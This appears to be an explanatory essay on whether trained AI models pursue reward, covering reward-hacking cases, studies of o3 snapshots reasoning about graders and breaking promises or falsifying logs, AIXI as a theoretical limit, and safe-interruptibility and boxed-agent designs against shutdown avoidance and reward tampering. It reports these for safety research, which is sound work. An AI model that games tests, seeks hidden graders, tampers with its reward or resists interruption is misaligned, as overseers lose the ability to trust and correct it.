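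Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with a value for every state and repeatedly passes value back from each state to the states that lead to it. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. After enough rounds, the drug's value would reach the learner's current state, and the learner would set off to get it. But such guarantees require more thorough exploration than any real-world learner could manage, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself.

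Michael Cohen, who led the 2022 paper on agents that intervene in their reward, thinks the comparison with evolution is weak. On Hear This Idea he said that evolution is a slow optimizer that can test a trait only by letting people live with it. Sperm banks, for instance, are too recent for evolution to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a learned model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and correct the policy before it encountered one. He expects better algorithms to be much faster than evolution at discarding policies that earn less reward.

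### Cohen's unfamiliar video games

Cohen's main reply is that, except in narrow tasks such as chess, an agent can't collect reward far better than people do across many kinds of task unless it is trying to. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* he imagines an agent that faces one new video game after another and plays each 50 times. At the start of a game it doesn't know what earns points, so to do well it has to test ideas about where the points come from.

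Suppose, for example, that each game has ten doors, and one of them, chosen at random for each game, scores a point every time the agent opens it. Over 50 turns, an agent that ignores the score and opens doors at random scores 5 points on average. An agent that tries the doors in order and then keeps opening the one that scored averages 45.5. Training on many such games will therefore strongly favour networks that read the score and act on it.

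Turner's side answered that the agent could play as people do, starting with expectations about what counts as success in a game and updating them as it goes. Cohen replied that this would lead to the same behavior, because the agent would treat reward as evidence of success, investigate what causes it, and then do more of whatever does. He also argued that an agent that had learned this strategy in games would consider it in other settings and find that it worked there too.

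The first part of his reply is convincing, but the second is less so. The ten doors example shows why an agent would pursue the score inside a game, but not what it would do where there is no score to read, or where raising the score would damage something else it had learned to value. A person can play a game for points without treating the rest of life that way. Cohen thinks an agent's deeper reason for wanting the score makes no difference, because any agent that deliberately raises its reward has an incentive to control where the reward comes from. In the interview he applied this to a program that learns to play Mario by watching the score at the bottom of the screen. If the program is trying to raise the score, it could do so by tampering with its view of the score.

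Turner's essay suggested that training on a broad range of tasks, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, might strengthen thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would help in every task while each specialized habit would help in only a few. But he added that such training equally favours agents that simply do the tasks.

### Why don't people maximize dopamine?

Both sides also use humans as evidence, since people have a reward system in the brain and mostly don't wirehead. Pope and Turner explain this with a theory of how people develop values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose reward centre responds when a friend smiles. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. This creates a "shard", an influence on decisions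 that becomes active in similar situations. In this theory, people come to value their friends, even though a chemical signal shaped that value.

According to Turner, agents then act to preserve these values. Someone who cares about dogs can foresee that a wire in their pleasure centre would make them stop caring, so they refuse it. The LessWrong post *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* gives a similar explanation. A new strategy that activated the reward system far more than any existing value would displace those values, so the values that last are the ones that steer people away from such strategies.

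Cohen doubts that people are a good guide to reinforcement learners, because he thinks many human wants are innate. People remember feeling attracted to others before anyone had touched them romantically, so past rewards can't have taught them the desire. Pope and Turner had argued that genes can hardly build in a fear of death, because each brain learns the concept of death for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. Cohen answers that genes evidently do something just as hard with sexual attraction, even if nobody can say how. If some human goals are innate, people get no signal about those goals that they could tamper with, a protection that a learner would lack if it got its goals only from reward. He also suspects that people have an innate distaste for cheating their own reward system, for example by chewing food and spitting it out when they are full.

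Defenders of shard theory reply that the theory never described people as blank slates. In CHAI's example the reward centre already responds to a smile, and genes could build in that response without locating the concept of friendship. This is a fair correction, though it doesn't fully explain a desire that seems to come before any relevant reward. Turner accepts that some people care strongly about reward. He also guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. The human evidence is therefore mixed, and it would be hard to apply to a language model in any case.

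### Where the two sides conflict

Some of the dispute is about wording. Cohen says that a chess program believes reward comes from winning, while someone else might say that it just wants to win. He thinks both describe the same program, as long as it has no doubt about where reward comes from. The descriptions lead to different predictions only for an agent that has such doubts and can test them.

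The two sides were also discussing different systems. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, which adjust a network directly and don't plan with a separate model of the world. Cohen's argument is about agents that learn such a model and use it to plan far ahead. AIXI plans this way, so Turner's essay doesn't contradict the predictions about AIXI. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target?* reports the view of the writer known as gwern that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do have reward as their target, which would make the methods Turner described a special case.

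The main disagreement is about large networks that companies train by policy gradients on a wide range of tasks. A network can learn to plan internally even if the method that trains it doesn't plan, so the training algorithm alone doesn't settle whether the network will pursue reward. Turner expected such networks to care mainly about things like tidying the trash. Cohen expects them to pursue reward more deliberately as training improves.

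### Cheating on tests

When reinforcement learning rewards a language model for code that passes a set of tests, the model often writes code that recognizes the tests and returns the expected answers without solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and many took it as proof that Turner was wrong.

Turner responds in *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. He points out that a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others used "reward hacking" for two different things. One is specification gaming, in which a system completes a task as specified but in a way its designers didn't intend. The other is reward optimization, in which a system tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner argues that nearly all the cheating so far is specification gaming. Commenting on OpenAI's results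 as TurnTrout, he writes that the model is trying to do things like pass the tests.

Turner's best evidence is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a study in which Anthropic trained Claude on a series of tasks meant to lead it gradually toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, or about 0.02%. This low rate supports Turner, but the models tested are several generations behind today's. He has also become less sceptical about reward optimization since 2022, when he argued that a system couldn't learn to seek reward early in training because it wouldn't yet know what reward was. He now accepts that language models know the concept from human text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it.

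Some cases are hard to classify. One commenter on the essay mentions a model that was supposed to speed up a function and instead overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another thinks that OpenAI's o3 wants to "solve the task", in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, but wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. A third asks why the difference matters, since a model in ordinary use has no reward number to overwrite. The reply was that if a model really pursued reward, developers could steer it with the reward they chose, and protecting the process that delivers reward would become more important. Future models that keep learning after release may also have a reward signal to attack.

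Newer models have continued to cheat. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reviews several cases. In June 2026 METR, which evaluates the abilities of AI models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

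Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, also found that snapshots of o3 from different points in its training looked for the script that would score their work. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the snapshots opened the script or searched for information about it in up to a third of samples. This resembles Cohen's player working out where the points come from. But a model that wanted only to pass the tests would have the same reason to study the script, so the finding doesn't show that the snapshots wanted reward itself.

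### Do models think about their graders?

Models sometimes mention graders, the automated processes that score their answers, in the reasoning they write before answering. Højmark and colleagues studied snapshots of o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. On tests designed to bring out the behaviour, the snapshots reasoned explicitly about a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy one in 39–42%, so the written reasoning probably doesn't show every case.

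Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. This is stronger evidence than a chain of thought because it shows that the representation affected the model's behaviour. It still doesn't identify the model's goal, since a model whose only goal was to pass the test could also represent the grader.

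### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When the grader rewards what the user wants, a model that serves the user behaves just like one that serves the grader. Højmark and colleagues distinguish the two by changing what the model believes the grader prefers. They generated articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which the grader had certain preferences, about 4,600 for each version of the world, and trained the model further on them. They chose this over stating the preferences in the prompt, which a model might disbelieve or take for a test.

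Changing one belief at a time isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader prefers one style of code may assume that users prefer it too. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each model. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and that users prefer ordinary loops, while the other learned the reverse. If the first copy then used list comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points in favour of the grader. A negative gap would mean that the model followed the users' preference.

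Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). It identified the right authority in most cases, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this to incomplete training, which is plausible because the original model already favoured the grader, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method detects loyalty to users.

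They then compared four o3 snapshots from early to late in training. Across 14 coding tests, the average gap in favour of the grader grew over the run, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leadership, changed much less. If the later snapshots had merely learned the documents better, those gaps should have grown too. The grader's gap grew clearly on two of the four main tests, and the results on the other two were mixed.

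In one experiment, the model promises a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, then can finish its task only by breaking the promise. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

| o3 snapshot | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
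|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise, and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by more than 60. A habit of finishing tasks can't explain this, because the late snapshot usually kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty, even though it believed the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify logs, showed the same pattern.

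Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Højmark and colleagues took versions of two openly available models that others had trained to reward-hack, and measured how far they followed the grader's preference about list comprehensions, a harmless matter of style. The gap in favour of the grader was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5 it rose only from 2 points to 15. Højmark and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and others (2025), who found that models trained on overt reward hacking became more likely to misbehave in unrelated situations.

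These results count against Turner's expectation that trained systems would have only a weak interest in reward. In the late snapshot, a belief about the grader outweighed both a promise and the wishes of the company that built the model. The trend also fits Cohen's prediction that more training would produce more deliberate pursuit of reward. But the snapshots had no safety training and were not the o3 that OpenAI released. The evidence comes mostly from coding, and the researchers can't rule out that something in the documents made the grader more persuasive. Their definition of reward-seeking is also broader than Turner's, covering models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and models that want it to protect some other goal from retraining.

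### What would show that a model pursues reward itself?

Turner has described what evidence would prove him wrong. After ordinary training, with no instruction to maximize reward, a system would have to choose getting more reward over completing its task in over 70% of cases where it could not do both, across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal, for instance by deceiving whatever assigns it.

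One o3 transcript comes close to the first part. A user asked for an odd number, but data in the prompt indicated that the grader would reward an even one, and the model gave an even number. This choice fits, but the researchers picked the example for illustration, and the model could have read the grader's preference as a second instruction.

Obvious tests can also make a model seem less devoted to its graders than it is. When a prompt described graders and users as preferring different code, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. A model devoted to its graders would do the same if it thought they were checking for loyalty to users.

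A closer test of whether a model pursues reward as AIXI does would have to separate the grader's approval from the number used in training. Researchers could give one copy of a model the false belief that a fault in the scoring software records the maximum score for any program written with double quotation marks, regardless of the grader's opinion, and give another copy the same belief about single quotation marks. A model that pursued the recorded reward would switch to whichever marks it believed triggered the fault, as AIXI would if it had learned the same thing. A model that had learned to pass tests or please graders would have little reason to change its style.

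The same approach could help to separate a desire for approval from a plan to avoid retraining. Researchers could make a model believe that a grader is still judging its answers but that nobody will use the scores to change it. A model that wanted approval would keep seeking it, while one that had sought approval only to protect another goal would no longer have a reason to. Researchers could run both experiments with small changes to Højmark and colleagues' method, which already implants false beliefs about what graders reward.

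## AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence

If AIXI stands only for the most that any machine could achieve, it matters less whether trained systems pursue reward. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report published in June 2026 and later revised, makes the fullest case for using AIXI this way. Genewein and colleagues describe two ways to reduce uncertainty about superintelligence. People can extrapolate upwards from today's systems, though a superintelligence may turn out to be very different, or work downwards from a theoretical limit.

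### A scale that continues past human level

Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that does about as well as the median person on most cognitive tasks, and "ASI" (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large organizations of experts in almost every field. By their rough test, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. AIXI is at the top of the scale because it has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score.

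AIXI gives a reason to doubt that progress has to stop near human level. In theory, there are algorithms that approximate AIXI and provably improve with more computing time, and nothing in the mathematics implies that they would get stuck at human level. Genewein and colleagues think that today's methods could perhaps reach superintelligence without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but they say the arguments for this are neither complete nor conclusive.

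There may still be practical barriers. Alexander Lerchner, one of the co-authors, suggests that systems trained on human concepts may be unable to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues consider a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it very unlikely that this model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. They say that AI's achievements so far can mostly be seen as recombining or exploring concepts that people supplied, and so don't refute Lerchner's suggestion.

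Genewein and colleagues consider the possibility that no single system gets past human level. Their reply depends on computing power, not on AIXI. They estimate that better chips, larger investments and better algorithms multiply the effective supply of computing power by about 1.5, 2.5 and 3 a year, which they round down to a combined factor of 10. Ten years at that rate would multiply the supply by 10 billion, so for every copy of a system people run today, they could run more copies than there are humans on Earth. It is an open question how much more a large group of copies could do than a single one. With low confidence, Genewein and colleagues expect AI either to stall before human level or to pass it fairly smoothly.

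### What the limit rules out

The clearest lesson from AIXI about superintelligence concerns how much a machine can learn from a given amount of data. One can score a predictor by its log loss, the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/8 gives a loss of 3 bits.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains why Solomonoff induction does well by this measure. If the shortest program for the true source μ is K bits long, its prediction M gives any sequence x at least 2^−K times the true probability, because μ is part of the mixture. Taking logarithms gives a limit on the extra loss:

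$$M(x) \ge 2^{-K}\mu(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log_2\frac{1}{M(x)} - \log_2\frac{1}{\mu(x)} \le K$$

The limit doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If K is 1,000, Solomonoff induction has a total loss at most 1,000 bits higher than that of a predictor given the source from the start. That is an average of at most 1 extra bit per symbol over the first thousand symbols and a thousandth of a bit over the first million.

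Other predictors can do better than AIXI's on particular sources, but none does better on average over all computable sources, weighted by the universal prior. If someone sets 100 switches by tossing a fair coin for each, no predictor, however intelligent, can predict them one by one with an expected loss below 100 bits. A superintelligence might learn a language from far fewer examples than a person needs, but it can't know things it has no evidence about.

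The case for AIXI as an upper limit is weaker for agents than for prediction. Hutter wrote in 2003 that he expected no other model to approach the behaviour of a fully informed agent faster than AIXI, but he based this on an analogy with prediction. Because AIXI can stop exploring too early, an agent with a better starting bias can outperform it in a particular environment.

Genewein and colleagues also list limits that come from physics, mathematics and logic, and conclude that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It could not send signals faster than light or write a program that decides whether every other program halts. It would have to wait for the results of experiments on living organisms or economies, because no simulation of them is precise enough. But they acknowledge that these limits leave open whether it could cure ageing, and that theoretical limits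 are often "vacuous" in practice. For example, no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large, but a program can play extremely well on modest hardware.

The same problem affects the 2022 argument about agents that intervene in their reward. Cohen assumed that an agent with enough options can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out. Genewein and colleagues list theoretical limits, but these don't rule out a machine that defeats people. Chess programs beat grandmasters without playing perfectly, and a machine competing with people would also only need to be better than them.

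### Comparing AIXI with a trained model

AIXI is a learning algorithm, so Genewein and colleagues say it should be compared with a model's architecture together with the algorithm that trains it, with performance scored over a whole lifetime of learning. Comparing AIXI directly with a finished language model is misleading. Today's chatbots would beat a newly started AIXI at a French vocabulary quiz, because AIXI would not yet have received any French text. A fair comparison with a trained model would first give AIXI the same training data.

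A large neural network may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests because its design suits them. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

The prediction that AIXI would experiment to find out what causes its reward, and then change its plans, applies to an agent that is still learning. The closest equivalent is a network during training, when rewards are still changing it. A released model usually has fixed parameters. It can learn within a conversation, but Genewein and colleagues list long-term continual learning among the clear weaknesses of today's models. If a released chatbot never tampers with its reward, that is therefore weak evidence against the prediction about AIXI, and a proof about AIXI doesn't show that the chatbot would tamper.

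### Does pretraining approximate universal prediction?

Pretraining adjusts a language model to reduce its log loss on an enormous amount of text. Better predictions make it possible to store the text in fewer bits, so Genewein and colleagues regard pretraining as a limited approximation of universal compression that improves with scale. They cite *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Jordi Grau-Moya and others, for the claim that this kind of training could in principle reach the universal limit.

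To have Solomonoff's guarantee, a network would need the property in the formula above, which means never giving a sequence less than some fixed fraction of the probability that a rival predictor gives it. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) proves that a predictor with this property eventually does as well as every rival in the class it covers. If the fraction is 1/1,000, the predictor loses at most about 10 bits more than the rival in total, which is negligible over a million words. The theorem doesn't show whether a particular trained network has this property, or for which rivals. A network might give almost no probability to a kind of pattern absent from its training data.

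Another argument for the link is that neural networks seem to be biased toward simple functions. Ebtekar and Cohen cite Buzaglo and others (2024), Lotfi and others (2024) and Mingard and others (2025) as evidence of this bias.

A single artificial neuron shows how such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose the neuron has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and b can each be −1, 0 or 1, there are 27 possible settings. In 16 of them, the neuron gives the same output whatever its inputs are. The other 11 each produce a different rule, such as "output 1 only if both inputs are 1". A random setting therefore gives one of the two simplest rules, "always output 0" or "always output 1", 59% of the time, although there are 16 possible rules for two inputs.

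The neuron also shows how this bias differs from the universal prior. No setting makes it output 1 exactly when its two inputs differ, so it in effect gives this rule a probability of zero and can't learn it from any amount of data. The universal prior gives the rule a positive probability, because a very short program can compute it. A larger network can represent this rule and many more, but any network of fixed size leaves some rules out, and the functions that are simple for a network need not be those with short programs. Networks and AIXI share a bias toward simplicity, but that doesn't make a network a universal predictor.

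### Can a predictor replace the planner?

AIXI also has a planner that searches through possible futures, which has no obvious equivalent in pretraining. Genewein and colleagues reply that the predictor could in principle do "most of the heavy lifting" in AIXI. They cite Self-AIXI, which predicts its own later actions instead of planning them, and a newer agent called AIQI.

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) presents AIQI, an agent that works without a planner or a model of its environment. AIQI uses its history to predict the total reward that will follow each possible action over the next H steps. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but sometimes acts at random. If ringing a bell has typically led to a total of 0.7 and staying quiet to 0.5, it will usually ring the bell, without needing to know why this works. AIQI learns the true total for an action only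 H steps later, so it adds totals to its record at intervals of at least H steps.

Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. The proof requires that the predictor's hypotheses include the true one. This requirement is hard to meet because AIQI's rewards depend on its own predictions, but reflective oracles solve the problem in theory.

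AIXI doesn't meet this standard of optimality, and neither does any other agent that never acts at random. AIQI can meet it because it never stops exploring. But the standard compares an agent only with the best policy available from its current situation. If a random action destroyed AIQI's chances of any future reward, AIQI would count as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better.

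The evidence from Self-AIXI is weaker than it first seemed. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues claimed in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, but Kim and Lee consider some assumptions in the proof ad hoc. They prove instead that Self-AIXI comes close to optimal. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that convergence can fail for some environments and universal machines, even if the agent plans a fixed number of steps ahead. For example, an agent that expects to abandon a long task halfway has no reason to start it, so it never finds out whether it would have finished.

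Language models also differ from these agents in what they learn from. AIQI learns from the results of its own actions, while pretraining uses records of what people did. Genewein and colleagues warn that such records may not contain enough information about cause and effect to teach a model to act well. They leave open how far reinforcement learning and the software that turns models into agents make up for this.

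### What can an unreachable optimum say about real machines?

The strongest objection to this use of AIXI is that real machines have limits that AIXI doesn't. They need memory, rules of thumb and abstractions because they can't consider every possibility. AIXI considers them all, so its definition doesn't explain which shortcuts work or what goes wrong when they fail. Similarly, someone who proved that perfect chess ends in a draw would learn almost nothing about how a strong chess program plays.

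More computing power alone won't bring machines close to AIXI. The running time of AIXItl, the computable variant, doubles with each extra bit of program length it considers. If computing power grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, AIXItl could consider programs about 3.3 bits longer each year. Over ten years that adds up to 33 bits, or about four characters of text. Genewein and colleagues concede that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing resources for steady gains, and are of more theoretical than practical interest.

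Researchers have tried to make AIXI more practical. In *The New AI*, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed replacing the universal prior with a "speed prior", which penalizes programs for running time as well as length. In *Goedel Machines* he accepted that AIXI is intractable, but valued it for clarifying the theoretical limits of machine learning. According to Genewein and colleagues, versions with a speed prior are still impractical. They think real progress will require better built-in assumptions as well as more computing power. Such assumptions speed up learning but usually limit how much can be learned.

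Genewein and colleagues compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. The comparison makes the theory look more useful than it currently is. An engineer can calculate an engine's highest possible efficiency from two temperatures and measure how far a real engine falls short. Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score of AIXI or any other agent, so nobody can tell how close a real machine is to the limit. Genewein and colleagues say they don't use the score literally. They also admit that universal-AI theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that people may build a superintelligence before anyone has unified the theory with deep learning.

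Critics can also object that an average over all computable worlds is the wrong measure for machines that will work in this one. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge this and consider counting only tasks that interest people, but strictly excluding all other tasks would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. Milder remedies are to change the universal machine so that relevant tasks get more weight, or to train on as much data from interesting sources as possible.

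The measure creates another problem for arguments about risk. Imagine an agent that acts exactly like AIXI until it sees a particular string of 100 random bits, and then does nothing forever. The environments that would show it this string have a total weight of roughly 2^−100, so its score is almost identical to AIXI's, even though it behaves nothing like AIXI once it sees the string. A camera's view of the Earth takes far more than 100 bits to describe, so what an agent does here would barely affect its score.

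Machines could therefore approach AIXI's score on the Legg-Hutter scale without behaving like AIXI on Earth. Genewein and colleagues themselves note that agents with similar scores below the maximum can have very different abilities. Predicting that advanced machines would seize their reward signals requires evidence about how they choose their actions, which a high score doesn't provide.

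## Proposed agents with no incentive to resist or to reach outside

Because AIXI's behaviour follows from its definition, researchers can change the definition and work out which dangerous incentives disappear. Universal-AI researchers have made two well-known attempts, one to remove an agent's reason to resist when people override it, and the other to remove its reason to want anything outside the room where it runs.

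### Why an agent might learn to avoid the red button

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or go out and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more, so it earns a reward of 1, while sorting earns 0.6. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and brings it inside to keep it dry, so it earns no reward. If both jobs take equally long, going out is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, which the person did not intend. A more capable robot might instead learn to disable the button that shuts it down.

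The robot goes wrong because it treats the interruption as part of its task. Deleting the interrupted trips from its experience is not a safe fix, since the deletions can introduce a bias of their own. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to let an interruption change the agent's behaviour for a while, so that the agent appears to have chosen a different policy. The agent then picks action a after history h with probability

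$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta\, I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1-\theta\, I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here π is the agent's own policy and π^INT is the policy that replaces it during an interruption, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. I(h) is 1 when the agent should be interrupted, for example because someone has pressed the button, and 0 when it shouldn't (values in between are possible). The number θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. It has to start below 1, because an agent that people always stopped at the same point would never learn what lies beyond it, but it must rise towards 1 over time.

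An agent is safely interruptible if its own policy approaches the best policy for a world without interruptions, no matter how often people interrupt it. In effect, after each interruption it acts as if there will be no more.

### Which learners are safely interruptible

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning methods that keep a table with the estimated value of each action in each state. After every step, they move their estimate for the action just taken towards the reward received plus the discounted value of what comes next. They differ in how they estimate that future value. Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes there.

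Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 0.9 per step by staying where it is, or 1 by moving to a second state. It could earn 1 again there, but people often force it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 1.8. Moving is worth 2 without interruptions, but at most 1.75 if the interruptions take effect at least half the time. Sarsa learns the lower value because it counts the forced actions, so it avoids the state where people interrupt it. Q-learning learns the value 2 and still moves to the second state. Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by having it update on an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

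Their proofs assume bounded rewards and a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. The agent also has to keep trying every action in every state while relying more and more on its best estimates. One suitable schedule sets θ to 1 − 1/log t at step t. With natural logarithms, the agent would ignore about 7% of calls for interruption after a million steps and about 5% after a billion. It decides at random at each step whether to obey, so someone who holds the button down will soon interrupt it, though perhaps too late to stop a robot from driving off a cliff.

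### An ideal agent that accepts interruptions

Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve in environments that can't be described by a table of states. AIXI is not safely interruptible there, because a safely interruptible agent has to learn the best behaviour eventually and AIXI can stop exploring too early. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start from an agent that Tor Lattimore and Hutter defined in 2011. It works through a numbered list of all deterministic computable environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. Occasionally it takes random actions for a stretch, and these stretches gradually get longer.

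In the original version, a period of exploration starts at step t with probability 1/t. Interruptions cut into exploration, so with exploration this rare, θ could rise only as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore 38% of interruptions after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability of exploring to about 1/(2√t), which lets θ rise on the faster schedule and reduces the share of ignored interruptions to 7% after the same number of steps.

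The proof relies on the order of the list. The agent permanently drops any environment that its history contradicts. Its history can never contradict the true environment, so its choice moves down the list and eventually stops at the true environment or an earlier one. If it stops at a wrong environment whose policy earns much less than the best one, some sequence of actions of a fixed length would expose the mistake. The agent has infinitely many uninterrupted random stretches at least that long, so it will eventually try that sequence by chance. Its average shortfall from the best policy therefore shrinks to zero, whether or not it is interrupted.

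Orseau and Armstrong present this as a counter-example to the claim that a superintelligence would resist being shut down. The counter-example is real but limited. It covers only deterministic environments, and it needs an agent that takes longer and longer runs of random actions in a world where some mistakes are permanent. As with the guarantee for AIQI, an agent that had ruined its own prospects could still meet this one.

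### What interruptibility leaves out

*Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) treats interruptibility as one part of corrigibility, the wider aim of building an advanced agent that lets its makers correct their mistakes. Safe interruptibility requires only that the agent not learn to avoid interruptions. An agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button again also has no reason to keep the button working. If a repair would speed up its work by 1% but cut the wire to the button, it would make the repair.

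The proposal also covers only interruptions that override the agent's choice of action. Cutting the power is instead an event in the environment, so an agent that has learned that a power cut ends its rewards still has a reason to prevent one. Orseau and Armstrong further assume that the designers have written a correct reward function. If an interruptible agent wanted to put a brick on its reward button, people could stop it, but it would try again as soon as they stopped interrupting it, because the design prevents it from learning from being interrupted.

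Safe interruptibility also conflicts with one remedy for the anvil problem. Wyeth's recalculating version of AIXI would learn about an override button the same way it learns about the magnet on its chip, and would avoid being overridden whenever that would reduce its reward. An agent that treats forced actions as its own, as safe interruptibility intends, has no reason to avoid the button, but learns little about its dependence on its hardware. Designers who wanted both kinds of safety would have to find a way for the agent to distinguish a person's override from damage.

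Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether they can adapt methods that adjust a policy directly, such as REINFORCE. They also leave aside scheduled interruptions. An agent that people stop at two o'clock every morning should prepare for it, but an agent that expects no further interruptions would not.

Later researchers have extended the definition of safe interruptibility to several agents learning together, where interrupting one changes what the others experience. Others have included a safe interruptibility problem in a set of small test worlds for learning agents. Both lines of work concern simple learners and don't test the result about the ideal agent, which no computer could run.

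### BoMAI's room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a relative of AIXI designed to have no incentive to affect the outside world. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and after each action the operator enters a text reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The operator is there to judge work that no program can score, such as a research proposal, and not as a safeguard.

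BoMAI acts in episodes with a fixed maximum length and chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every remaining step counts as a reward of 0. The next episode starts only when an operator returns and begins it, which locks the door again.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and BoMAI earns 0.6 a step by answering questions well, for a total of 60. If it instead persuaded the operator at step 40 to leave the room and seize a power station on its behalf, its rewards would stop there, for a total of 24. Nothing the operator did afterwards could add to that total, even taking over the whole planet. Cohen and colleagues therefore present BoMAI as an exception to instrumental convergence. It may still have an incentive to gain influence inside the room, where flattering the operator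 could raise its reward.

The design needs both the sealed room and the short episodes. An agent with an internet connection might take over its reward before a short episode ended. An agent in a sealed room could send the operator out to arrange higher rewards for it in later episodes, if it cared about them.

### Why BoMAI needs a penalty on memory

This design helps only if BoMAI understands its incentives correctly. Cohen and colleagues point out that someone could later alter the rewards for a finished episode, which are stored in a computer's memory. BoMAI might therefore consider two models of the world. In one, its reward is the number the operator enters. In the other, its reward is whatever number the memory ends up holding, so BoMAI could gain by tricking the operator into tampering with the machine after leaving. As with the box and the camera, past rewards fit both models equally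 well, even though the agent's real incentives are harmless.

Cohen and colleagues break the tie with BoMAI's prior. Each world model is a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. The other has a fixed number of cells, ℓ, and is the only one available during an episode. The prior multiplies a model's weight by β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. A model in which rewards depend only on the room can leave any calculation about the outside until the episode is over. A model in which tampering raises the reward has to compute the operator's later behaviour before it can predict the reward, which takes memory during the episode.

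Suppose the tampering model's program is 30 bits shorter than the harmless model's but needs 20 more memory cells. With β = 1/2, the shorter length outweighs the memory penalty, and the tampering model is about 1,000 times as probable. With β = 1/4, the harmless model is about 1,000 times as probable. Designers therefore need a small enough β, but nobody can calculate how small it must be.

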